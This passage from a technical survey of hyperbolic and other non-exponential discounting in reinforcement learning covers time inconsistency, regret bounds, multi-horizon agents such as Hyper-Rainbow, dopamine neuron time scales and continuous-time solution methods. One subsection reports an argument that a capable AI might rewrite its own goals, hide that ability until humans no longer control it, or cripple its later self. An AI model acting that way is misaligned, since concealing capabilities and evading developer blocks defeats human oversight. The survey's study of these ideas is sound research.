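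Growing horizons are also harder for an agent that learns returns directly. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI, which they describe as the first universal agent proven to be near-optimal without modelling its environment. AIQI uses its history to predict the return from each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random to explore. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can eventually get within any chosen margin of the best possible value, assuming that the correct predictor is among the candidates it considers. This assumption is demanding because future returns depend on AIQI's own behaviour.

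The main proof for AIQI uses exponential discounting. It extends to other weights fixed to the step at which a reward arrives, provided that the ratio between successive weights eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. The extension doesn't cover power discounting with weights 1/(t(t + 1)), because their ratio is t/(t + 2), which approaches 1. AIQI also learns from returns measured over a fixed number of steps, and no fixed number can keep covering most of the horizon, which keeps growing under power discounting. Whether a different agent of this type could use power discounting remains open.

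### An agent that always waits

A simple environment shows how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step, the agent can either wait or collect a reward, but it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

An agent with a constant horizon of two steps gives full weight to the current reward and the next one and ignores all later ones. If it follows the naive policy, at each step it takes the first action of the plan that looks best at that moment, as if its later selves would carry out the rest.

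| Step | Collect now | Wait and collect at the next step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | wait |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | wait |

The agent always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. A longer horizon doesn't help, because with a horizon of 100 steps, the agent always plans to collect 99 steps later.

An exponential agent with a gamma of 0.9 plans at step 1 to collect at step 3, because collecting at steps 1 to 4 is then worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, respectively. When it reaches step 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.72, so it collects as planned.

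A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 also avoids the trap, even though it fails the consistency test. At step 1 it assigns a value of 1/2 to collecting and 1/3 to waiting one step, and later steps are worth even less, so it collects immediately. A hyperbolic agent tends to stop waiting too soon, but this environment penalizes waiting too long.

Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which amounts to using a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems to be rare in such programs, presumably because most games don't keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

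An agent that never collects its reward may still be consistent. Hutter uses almost the same environment to show a problem with undiscounted rewards. An agent with a fixed lifetime waits until its last step to collect, so the wait grows without limit as the lifetime does. An immortal agent that followed this pattern would never collect, but it would also never change its plan.

### How much a small inconsistency can cost

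Real agents are rarely exactly consistent, because computers round numbers and planning programs stop searching at some depth. Lattimore and Hutter prove that nearly consistent weights can cause only a small loss. They measure this loss as regret, which is the value of the committed policy minus the value of the naive policy, both judged by the weights at step 1. The committed policy picks the best plan according to those weights and follows it to the end.

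The distance between two ages, D(j, k), is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights on the steps that both still have ahead. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T - 1, T)

where T is the first step at which the committed policy expects no more than ε of further value, by the first weights. The bound adds up the small changes between successive ages, so slow drift can still cause a large loss over a long life. This is sometimes unavoidable. If all the distances equal δ, the bound is about Tδ, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret is close to (T - 2)δ. The agent in that case gives no weight to the reward of the current step, so it keeps postponing a steady income that would start one step later.

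Rounding errors cause very little regret. Suppose a task gives no reward after step 1,000 and rounding changes each weight by at most 10⁻⁹ from one age to the next. Each distance is then at most 10⁻⁶, and about a thousand of them add up to a regret of no more than 0.001.

The designer has to put the weights on a common scale before using the bound. An exponential agent that always gives the current step a weight of 1 is consistent, but its weight on each future step rises as it ages. The distance between its weights at successive ages is 1, so the bound is useless. Writing the weights as powers of gamma counted from step 1 leaves the policy unchanged and makes the distances 0.

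For a program that discounts exponentially but searches only H steps ahead, the weights differ between successive ages only at the step that has just come into view. Adding up the distances gives

regret ≤ 2γ^H (1 - γ^H)/(1 - γ)

With gamma at 0.99, the bound on regret is 46 for a search depth of 100 steps, 1.3 for 500 and 0.009 for 1,000. Since the discount weights add up to 100, a search as deep as the effective horizon has almost no useful guarantee, while one ten times deeper is nearly as good as a search that never stops. The actual regret may be far below the bound. For the two-step agent above, the bound is 4, but the regret is 2/3, which is the value of the reward it planned to collect.

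### Naive, committed and equilibrium policies

If the weights are far from consistent, the designer has to decide what the agent should do about its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the options with an agent that starts with weights of 2, 1 and 2 on the first three steps. At step 2, its weights on steps 2 and 3 change from 1 and 2 to 3 and 1. The new weights aren't a rescaling of the old ones, so the agent is inconsistent.

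At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4, which ends the task, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at step 2 between a reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step 3.

The agent's first weights value the immediate reward at 2 × 4 = 8 and continuing and then waiting at 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9, so continuing and then waiting is the best plan at the start. But at step 2 the agent values taking 3 immediately at 3 × 3 = 9 and waiting at 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. It abandons the plan and takes the 3, an outcome worth only 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 by its first weights.

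An equilibrium policy, from which no later self gains by changing only its own action, takes this into account. The agent finds it here by working backwards. Its self at step 2 will take the 3, so continuing is really worth 5, and the agent should take the immediate reward worth 8.

| Policy | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value by the weights at step 1 | Remaining value by the weights at step 2 |
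|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Equilibrium | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |

The last column shows that the naive policy fails only when judged by the first self's weights. By the weights at step 2, it gives the best result and the equilibrium policy gives the worst. Calling the committed policy best therefore assumes that policies should be judged by the first self's weights, which a designer may want if those weights express the agent's purpose.

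The committed policy also requires a way to restrict the agent's later choices. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours away the drink in the morning to avoid temptation that evening. An agent that foresees its own choice at step 2 would give up as much as 0.5 of its reward at step 1 to remove the tempting option. By its first weights, that sacrifice lowers the total by 1, while removing the option raises it from 8 to 9. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to follow its plan.

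For a consistent agent, all three policies have the same value at every step. For an inconsistent one, the equilibrium policy isn't just the best policy under some other set of weights. Suppose the tempting reward at step 2 is cut from 3 to 1. The later self now prefers to wait, so the equilibrium agent continues at step 1 instead of taking the immediate reward. An agent that maximises one weighted sum wouldn't make this switch, because the cut affects neither the immediate reward nor the rewards from waiting.

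### Existence and choice of equilibria

Working backwards requires a last step, which a universal agent may not have. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium policy still exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the value of distant rewards approaches zero.

The proof starts by changing the environment so that it gives no reward after some step. Working backwards from that step then gives an equilibrium. The proof repeats this with later and later cut-offs. Since each history allows only finitely many actions, some sequence of these equilibria agrees on longer and longer initial stretches and so converges to a single policy. If one self could gain by departing from that policy, it could also gain under a sufficiently late cut-off, because the rewards after the cut-off hardly matter. But the policies for those cut-offs are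 equilibria, so no such gain is possible.

There may be several equilibria with different results. The agent with a two-step horizon has exactly two in the environment where it always waits:

- collect at odd steps and wait at even steps, which earns 1/2 at step 1
- collect at even steps and wait at odd steps, which earns 2/3 at step 2

Under either policy, when the current self is supposed to collect, the next self would wait, so waiting would earn nothing within the current self's horizon. When the current self is supposed to wait, the next self will collect a larger reward. Both policies are therefore stable, and both improve on the naive policy, which earns nothing.

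The first self prefers the second policy and, because it moves first, can choose that policy by waiting. But the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one the selves will settle on, and in a larger task the choice may not be obvious. The agent also has to know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter say the problem of selecting an equilibrium has received surprisingly little study, and they take it as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

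### Agents that would bind their later selves

An agent that can modify itself can instead make its discount weights consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider a highly capable AI system that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it must choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it would take the 16.

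The system could prevent this on Monday by replacing its discount function 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the system waits. The new weights pass Lattimore and Hutter's test because each date keeps the weight it had on Monday. An agent that updates on survival would use the same weights, apart from a change of scale, but this system uses them to control its later choices, not because it has learned anything about risk.

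Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would usually try to preserve their goals, except when changing them would influence how others behave. Miller and Yampolskiy apply this exception to a system's own later selves, whose preferences differ from its current ones.

They also give reasons why a system might not make the change. Its developers may have blocked it from rewriting its goals, or it may hide its ability to do so until humans no longer control it. It might instead control its later self by other means, such as reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information until following the old plan seems safest. This works poorly if the later self will face situations that the earlier one can't predict. Time could also be a problem, because fewer days would pass for a system that travels close to the speed of light than for a copy that stays behind.

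These arguments are informal, with no experiments, and apply only to a system that predicts its own later choices, since a naive agent has no reason to bind itself. Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that a system whose goals emerge unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That is true of sliding functions, which tie weights to delays, because only exponential discounting is consistent among them. But any list of weights makes an agent consistent if each weight stays with its date. The claim therefore depends on whether training tends to produce weights tied to delays or to dates, and we can't determine that by counting the possible functions.

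## Learning hyperbolic values from many exponential ones

Temporal-difference learning can't learn hyperbolic values directly, because a stored hyperbolic value doesn't show how far away the rewards are. The usual solution is to learn many exponential values at the same time, each with its own gamma, and add them up.

### Why a direct update fails

The simplest attempt at hyperbolic discounting replaces gamma in the update with the hyperbolic weight for one step, 1/(1 + k). This number is the same at every step, so the agent still discounts exponentially. With k = 1, it gives a reward ten steps away a weight of 1/1,024 instead of the hyperbolic weight of 1/11.

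Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated this problem with two versions of a ten-step wait. The agent either stayed in a single state throughout or passed through ten states that lasted one step each. An agent that applied the hyperbolic formula to the time spent in each state discounted hyperbolically in the first version and exponentially in the second. Its preferences therefore depended on how the designer had divided up the wait.

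William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed another recursion in 2010, in which the discount on a step depends on the stored value. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, give it as

v(s) = r + v(s′)/(1 + k v(s′)/M)

where M is the total reward the agent expects in the trial. For a single reward of size M, this is exact. If the next state's value is M/(1 + kt), the formula gives M/(1 + kt + k), which is the hyperbolic value from one step further back. M supplies the information that the stored value lacks. With k = 1, a stored value of 5 becomes 2.5 if M is 5 and 3.33 if M is 10.

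The recursion doesn't work for several rewards. Suppose two rewards of 10 are one and two steps away and k is 1. Discounted separately, they are worth 5 + 3.33 = 8.33, but the recursion gives 9.09 because each reward reduces the discount on the other. The return in reinforcement learning is a sum of separately discounted rewards, so the recursion doesn't compute it.

People may not value rewards this way either. Zarr and colleagues asked 25 people to choose between immediate and later hypothetical payments, including sequences of three $1,000 payments. A model that applies hyperbolic discounting to each payment separately fitted the choices better than the recursion did. But exponential discounting was the best model for more people than any other (seven), and its average fit wasn't significantly worse than that of separate hyperbolic discounting.

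### A vote among many learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish kept exponential discounting but put many small learners, called micro-agents, inside one agent. Each micro-agent had its own gamma, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and learned its own values. The agent chose actions by a vote in which every micro-agent's values counted equally. With 200 micro-agents, the agent's overall discounting matched a hyperbolic curve with a fit of 0.9999 out of 1.

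They also tested the agent's choices with a procedure adapted from Mazur. They offered it a small reward and a large one, fixed the delay to one, and adjusted the delay to the other until the agent chose both equally often. If the large reward is twice the size of the small one, a hyperbolic agent accepts two extra steps of delay on the large reward for each step added to the small reward's delay, while an exponential agent accepts only one extra step. The simulated agent behaved like a hyperbolic agent.

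The agent discounts hyperbolically only if each micro-agent has its own values. When all the micro-agents shared one table of values, the agent discounted exponentially over the chain of ten states, because each step multiplied the shared value by the average gamma, 1/2. The agent was also more patient when a larger share of the micro-agents had high gammas and less patient when a larger share had low ones.

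### The integral over gammas

The vote works because the average of γ^t over all gammas between 0 and 1 is a hyperbolic weight:

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. For other values of k, the gammas need unequal weights w(γ):

∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + kt), with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k - 1)

This follows because w(γ) times γ^t is (1/k) γ^(1/k + t - 1), and the integral of that is (1/k)/(1/k + t), which equals 1/(1 + kt). The weights are Sozou's prior over hazards in another form. If the hazard λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, then w(γ) is the probability density of γ = e^(-λ). With k = 0.05, half of the weight is on values of γ above 0.966.

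Fedus and colleagues use this integral to turn exponential values into hyperbolic ones. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of the state at step n is

v(s) = E[ Σ_t ( ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ ) r(n+t) ]

v(s) = ∫ w(γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(n+t) ] dγ

v(s) = ∫ w(γ) v_γ(s) dγ

where v_γ(s) is the ordinary discounted value under γ, which temporal-difference methods can learn. The second line swaps the sum and the integral, which requires the returns to be finite. Fedus and colleagues meet this condition by considering only tasks that end.

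The same method works for any discount function that is a weighted mixture of exponential ones. Fedus and colleagues derive the first two rows of this table, and the other two follow from a similar calculation.

| Discount function | Weights on the exponential values |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + kt) | (1/k) γ^(1/k - 1) |
| (1 - e^(-kt))/(kt), from a uniform belief about the hazard | 1/(kγ) for gammas between e^(-k) and 1, otherwise 0 |
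| Power, 1/(1 + kt)² | (1/k²) (-ln γ) γ^(1/k - 1) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, with parameters β and γ | β on the value under γ, and 1 - β on the value under a gamma of 0 |

Quasi-hyperbolic values are the easiest to learn this way because they need only two exponential values and no integral. A constant-horizon discount function can't be written as a mixture of exponentials with positive weights, because any exponential with gamma above 0 gives some weight to rewards beyond the horizon.

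### Replacing the integral with a sum

An agent can't learn infinitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues choose a limited set of gammas and approximate the integral with rectangles:

q(s, a) ≈ Σ_i (γ_(i+1) - γ_i) w(γ_i) q_i(s, a)

Here q_i is the action value under γ_i. Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at its left edge, so the sum is too low wherever the curve rises. With k = 1 and a delay of one step, the curve is γ and the true weight is 0.5. Four equal intervals give (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75)/4 = 0.375. The next table also shows longer delays and finer intervals.

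| Steps away | True weight | 4 intervals | 10 intervals | 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.000003 | 0.0057 |

The approximation is worst at long delays, where the discount depends almost entirely on gammas near 1. With ten equal intervals, the highest gamma in the sum is 0.9, so rewards 100 steps away hardly count.

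Fedus and colleagues therefore space the gammas unevenly, with more of them near 1. They set γ_i = (1 - b^i)^k and choose b so that the last gamma equals a chosen maximum, which has to stay below 1 to keep learning stable.

This maximum changes the discount function. If the highest gamma is g, then even infinitely many gammas below it give a weight of

g^(1/k) × g^t/(1 + kt)

The first factor is the same for every delay, so it doesn't affect choices. The rest is the hyperbolic weight multiplied by g^t, so the agent discounts exponentially as well as hyperbolically. For their Atari agents, Fedus and colleagues list ten gammas, a k of 0.01 and a maximum gamma of 0.99. That k and maximum give the following weights, even without any error from the rectangles.

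| Steps away | Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | Hyperbolic, gammas up to 0.99 only | Exponential, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.822 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.183 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 |

An agent with these settings is less patient than an exponential agent with a gamma of 0.99, and it lacks the long tail that distinguishes hyperbolic discounting. The designer has to raise the maximum gamma to restore the tail. Changing k doesn't help, because the factor g^t doesn't depend on k.

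### One network with many value heads

Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave each micro-agent a separate table, which isn't practical for tasks with large state spaces. Fedus and colleagues use a single neural network with several value heads, each of which estimates returns under its own gamma. The agent works as follows:

1. The network turns the current state, such as the picture on a game screen, into a list of features.
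2. Each value head uses those features to compute one value per action. A head is only a single layer, so it adds little computation.
3. After each transition, every head shifts its estimate towards the reward plus its own gamma times its own value for the next state.
4. The agent adds up the heads' values with the weights from the sum and takes the action with the highest total.

The integral is valid only if all the heads estimate values for the same policy. In ordinary Q-learning, each head is trained as if the agent will later take the actions that are best under that head's gamma. The heads can therefore estimate values for different policies, and their weighted sum may be higher than the value of any single policy. The agent also chooses actions based on the state alone, although the best policy under hyperbolic weights can depend on how much time has passed.

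### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method on a simple task, Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i, so path 2 takes 4 steps to reach a reward of 2 and path 8 takes 64 steps to reach a reward of 8. The agent trains without any hazard. In the test, each episode has a hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die before it reaches the reward. The expected reward from path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²).

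The table compares agents with different discount functions. The errors are the mean squared differences between the agent's values and the expected rewards, averaged over the paths. The last two columns follow from the formulas for the path values.

| Discounting | Error | Path with the highest value | Expected reward on that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 | 4 or 5 | 2.22 |
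| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | 6 | 2.14 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 7 | 2.03 |

With the correct k, the hyperbolic agent's values are almost exact, while every exponential agent has an error of at least 0.566. An exponential agent with a gamma of 0.975 still picks one of the two best paths, but it would choose the worse path if only paths 2 and 8 were open. It values path 2 at 1.81 and path 8 at 1.58, although their expected rewards are 1.67 and 1.90.

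Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable even when the agent has the wrong k, but their results only partly support this. Halving k gives a larger error than a gamma of 0.975, and quadrupling k leads to the worst choice in the table. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a gamma of 0.975. A well-chosen gamma was therefore nearly as accurate as hyperbolic discounting when the agent assumed the wrong shape for the hazard distribution.

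The maximum gamma also affects the hyperbolic agent's error. Lowering the maximum from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233, and lowering it to 0.95 raised the error to 1.638.

### Atari and the source of the improvement

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and called the result Hyper-Rainbow. They trained it on 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three runs per game. It beat ordinary Rainbow on 14 of the 19 games, sometimes by a large margin.

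Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values under many gammas and uses hyperbolic values to choose its actions. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which has the same value heads as Hyper-Rainbow but acts only on the values for the highest gamma. They found no significant difference between Multi-Rainbow and Hyper-Rainbow on the 19 games. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning over many horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

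Fedus and colleagues describe learning the extra values as an auxiliary task, a prediction task that an agent learns mainly because it improves the rest of the network. Predicting returns over both short and long horizons requires the shared layers to represent more features of the game, which the head that chooses actions can also use. A designer can get this benefit while still discounting exponentially.

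On the full set of 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on three. It scored about 65,000 in Seaquest, compared with about 11,800 for Rainbow, but about 900 in Private Eye, compared with about 21,600 for Rainbow. Each game had only three runs, so these differences are weak evidence about any individual game.

The auxiliary task worked badly with prioritised replay, one of Rainbow's components, which makes an agent learn more often from stored transitions with large temporal-difference errors. Fedus and colleagues set the priorities by averaging these errors over all the heads. In a test on ten games, adding prioritised replay to a multi-horizon agent lowered its results on four: Pong, Venture, Gravitar and Zaxxon. Prioritised replay had helped ordinary Rainbow on at least three of those. Using only the error of the head with the highest gamma seemed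 to work better, but those runs were only about half finished.

The Atari comparison is a weak test of hyperbolic discounting itself. The games have little of the uncertain hazard that would make hyperbolic discounting useful. Also, because the maximum gamma was 0.99, the agent's weights weren't close to hyperbolic at long delays. The comparison explains why Hyper-Rainbow beat Rainbow on these games, but an agent with truly hyperbolic weights could still do better in a task with an unknown risk.

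### Unfamiliar levels and teams of agents

Later work suggests that the discount an agent acts on can matter. Ali describes tests on procedurally generated games, in which a program creates new levels and the agent has to play some it never saw in training. Policy-gradient agents, which adjust their policies directly, did better than their baselines when they used hyperbolic discounting and learned over several horizons. Ali and colleagues separately studied agents that learn action values. They found that learning over many horizons wasn't enough by itself, and that performance also depended on whether the agent acted on hyperbolic or exponential values.

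This differs from the Atari result. New levels might make the agent less certain about its risks, which is when hyperbolic discounting should help. But Ali gives no effect sizes and doesn't measure the hazard in these games, so this explanation is untested.

Ali also proposes giving each member of a cooperative team its own gamma, so that some agents are short-sighted and others plan far ahead. Such a team doesn't discount hyperbolically in the way the vote among micro-agents does, because micro-agents combine their values to choose one action, whereas each team member acts on its own values. *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, a dissertation from Kansas State University, applies hyperbolic discounting to multi-agent systems and reports that it could improve cooperation. The dissertation also tests a discount function with a second parameter for sensitivity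 to delay.

### Learning how much each horizon should count

In the methods described so far, the discount function fixes the weight on each gamma. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let the agent learn the weights. Their agent keeps ten value tables, with gammas from 0.5 to 1, and a small network sets each table's weight in each state. The network learns to make the combined values satisfy the Bellman equation with gamma at 1. The goal is therefore the total undiscounted reward, and the weights needn't produce a hyperbolic curve or any other fixed discount function.

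Samiei and colleagues first tried each gamma separately on three grid tasks and found that different horizons worked best.

| Task | Rewards | Best effective horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | a goal worth 40, with lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | a jackpot of 36 that disappears after a time limit, and eight rewards of 0.5 | 128 steps |

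They then trained the adaptive agent on the three tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes on each and ten runs in total. Its return stayed between 36 and 40, close to the best results for single gammas. In foraging, it gave most of the weight to gammas that had worked well on their own, and in goal reaching it did so in all but two runs. In the four rooms, it favoured gammas that had worked less well in five runs. It still reached the jackpot every time but collected the small rewards less consistently.

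The agent didn't have to detect task changes itself, because Samiei and colleagues reset its exploration rate at each switch and gave it a learning rate chosen for the new task. They didn't compare it with other methods that adapt gamma. It is still unclear whether the learned weights work in a neural network, where the heads share features and can interfere with one another.

### Time scales in dopamine neurons

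Neuroscience gives some support to the idea of many learners with different gammas. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are thought to signal something like the temporal-difference error. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found that individual dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors.

Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. Across 50 neurons, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For 43 neurons, they also estimated the discount factor from a virtual-reality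 task. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a stable property of the neuron.

An earlier study had concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues think it reached this conclusion because it used unexpected rewards to measure the response at zero delay. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to surprises, which would make the discount curve look steeper at the start.

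Values under several gammas carry information that a single value doesn't. With gamma at 0.9, an immediate reward of 9 and a reward of 10 one step later have the same value, but with gamma at 0.5 they are worth 9 and 5, so the delay can be inferred from the two values together. Masset and colleagues used this principle to estimate, from the neurons' responses to the odours, when the water would arrive. In simulations, they also trained a network to work out the hyperbolic value of a cue from exponential values. It did so reliably only when those values came from more than one gamma.

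Studies of other animals also found a range of time scales. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats have different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, which receives input from dopamine neurons. In monkeys, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one presumed dopamine neuron with a best-fitting gamma of 0.66 and another, in a different part of the midbrain, with a gamma of 0. Researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) found that dopamine neurons together represent possible rewards that differ in size and timing.

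It is less clear whether animals combine these signals to make hyperbolic choices. Masset and colleagues measured how much the mice licked in anticipation of the water, as a sign of how steeply each animal discounted. They found no correlation between this licking and the neurons' discount factors.

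## Finding the best policy for a non-exponential discount

A weighted sum of exponential values gives the correct hyperbolic value of a fixed policy. Finding the best policy is harder, because value heads with different gammas may assume different future actions, and the best action in a state may depend on how much time has passed.

### A choice between stopping and going

Suppose an agent's discount function is d(t) = ½ × 0.5^t + ½ × 0.9^t, so it needs only two value heads with equal weights. The agent can stop and receive a reward of 0.8 immediately, or it can go and reach a second choice at step 1. There it can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait until step 4 for a reward of 2.

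| Plan | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go, then take the 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.700 |
| Go, then wait for the 2 | 0.125 | 1.312 | 0.719 |
| Go, with a different plan in each head | 0.5 | 1.312 | 0.906 |

Stopping is the best plan. But if each head learns by ordinary Q-learning, the head with gamma at 0.5 values going as if the agent will take the 1, and the head with gamma at 0.9 values it as if the agent will wait for the 2. Their average for going is 0.906, more than any single plan is worth, so the agent goes. At step 1 it values the 2, now three steps away, at 2 × d(3) = 0.854, so it takes the 1. Discounted from the start, this outcome is worth 0.700.

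Separate heads can overvalue an action but never undervalue it, because averaging each head's highest value gives a result at least as high as averaging the heads' values for each action and then taking the highest. They overvalue actions that lead to choices on which short-sighted and far-sighted heads disagree.

This mistake is different from following the naive policy. A naive agent compares whole plans, so it would stop here, and so would agents with committed or equilibrium policies. The three policies differ if the reward for stopping is 0.71:

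| Policy | Actions | Value by the weights at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | go, then wait for the 2 | 0.719 |
| Equilibrium | stop | 0.710 |
| Naive | go, then take the 1 | 0.700 |

### What Hyper-Rainbow's heads assume

Fedus and colleagues describe the learning step as standard Q-learning, which suggests that each of Hyper-Rainbow's heads is updated using its own best next action. If so, the agent can overvalue actions, as in the example. The problem couldn't show up in Pathworld because the agent makes only one decision there. Multi-Rainbow avoids it by using a single head to choose actions.

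A designer can remove the disagreement by updating every head with the same next action, the one with the highest combined value. In the example, both heads would then learn values for taking the 1, so going would be worth 0.700 and the agent would stop. If learning with fixed weights converges, the result is an equilibrium policy, since each action is best given what the agent will do later. To get the committed policy, the designer also has to change the weights.

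### Adding the clock to the state

If the agent starts at the second choice, it should take the reward of 1, because waiting is worth only 0.854. If it reaches that choice at step 1, the best plan as valued from the start is to wait, because waiting is worth 0.719 and taking the 1 is worth 0.700. The state and the rewards are the same in both cases, so no stationary policy is right in both. The designer has to include the number of elapsed steps in the state.

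The recursion for varying factors then applies, with f(n) = d(n+1)/d(n) as the factor for step n. The action value at step n is

q(n, s, a) = E[ r + f(n) max_a′ q(n+1, s′, a′) ]

Schultheis and colleagues give this equation for discrete time, and Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use it for agents that learn from experience. In the example, waiting is worth 2 × d(4)/d(1) = 1.027 at step 1, so the agent would wait if it got there. Valued from the start, waiting is worth 0.7 × 1.027 = 0.719, so the agent stops.

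The recursion computes the committed policy because it only rescales the agent's initial discount weights. It also makes the learning problem larger. A table for a task of 1,000 steps needs up to 1,000 times as many entries, while a neural network takes the time step as an extra input and has to learn how values change with it.

### The equation in continuous time

Schultheis and colleagues mainly study tasks in which time and the state change continuously. Write V(x, t) for the highest expected return from state x at time t, and λ(t) for the expected hazard at that time. Over a short interval Δ, the agent survives with probability of about 1 - λ(t)Δ, so

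V(x, t) = max_a { RΔ + (1 - λ(t)Δ) E[V(x′, t + Δ)] }

where R is the reward per unit of time. Suppose action a moves the state at speed b, with random fluctuations of size σ. The expected value then changes by (∂V/∂t + b ∂V/∂x + ½σ² ∂²V/∂x²)Δ during the interval. Subtracting V from both sides, dividing by Δ and letting Δ shrink to zero gives

λ(t) V = max_a [ R + ∂V/∂t + b ∂V/∂x + ½σ² ∂²V/∂x² ]

This is a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. The left side is the value the agent expects to lose to the hazard per unit of time. The right side is the reward it collects plus the expected growth in value. Under exponential discounting λ is constant, so if nothing else in the task depends on time, ∂V/∂t is zero and the agent doesn't need to keep track of time.

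For example, an agent whose prior over the hazard is a gamma distribution with α = 3 and β = 1 has an expected hazard of 3/(1 + t). If it receives a steady reward of 1, its value is V = (1 + t)/2, which rises over time because the expected hazard falls. Both sides of the equation then equal 1.5.

### Solving the equation by collocation

Most tasks have no such simple formula for V. Schultheis and colleagues use collocation, which means adjusting a flexible function until it satisfies an equation at many sampled points. Their function is a neural network that takes the state and time and outputs a value. Each round of training has four steps:

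1. Sample 10,000 states and times at random.
2. Compute the network's value at each point and the derivatives of that value.
3. Find the action that makes the right side of the equation largest, then subtract the left side.
4. Adjust the network to make the squares of these differences smaller.

Time has no upper limit, so the network receives 1 - e^(-0.2t) instead of t, which keeps the input between 0 and 1. Schultheis and colleagues sample this input uniformly, so half of the sampled times are below about 3.5.

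A network can satisfy the equation and still give the wrong values. In the example with a steady reward of 1, (1 + t)/2 + C(1 + t)³ satisfies the equation for any number C, but only C = 0 gives the true value. Schultheis and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a very short-sighted agent. They add 50 to α, which makes the expected hazard very high, and reduce the added amount to zero over the first 50,000 rounds.

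Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on the investment and line tasks described earlier. On eight processor cores, training took about 50 minutes (125,000 rounds) for the investment task and about 30 minutes (100,000 rounds) for the line task. The method finds the committed policy and needs no fixed horizon. However, it needs a full model of the task, including how each action changes the state, and it can handle only a finite set of actions. They also expect it to converge slowly when the state space is large.

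### When to start investing

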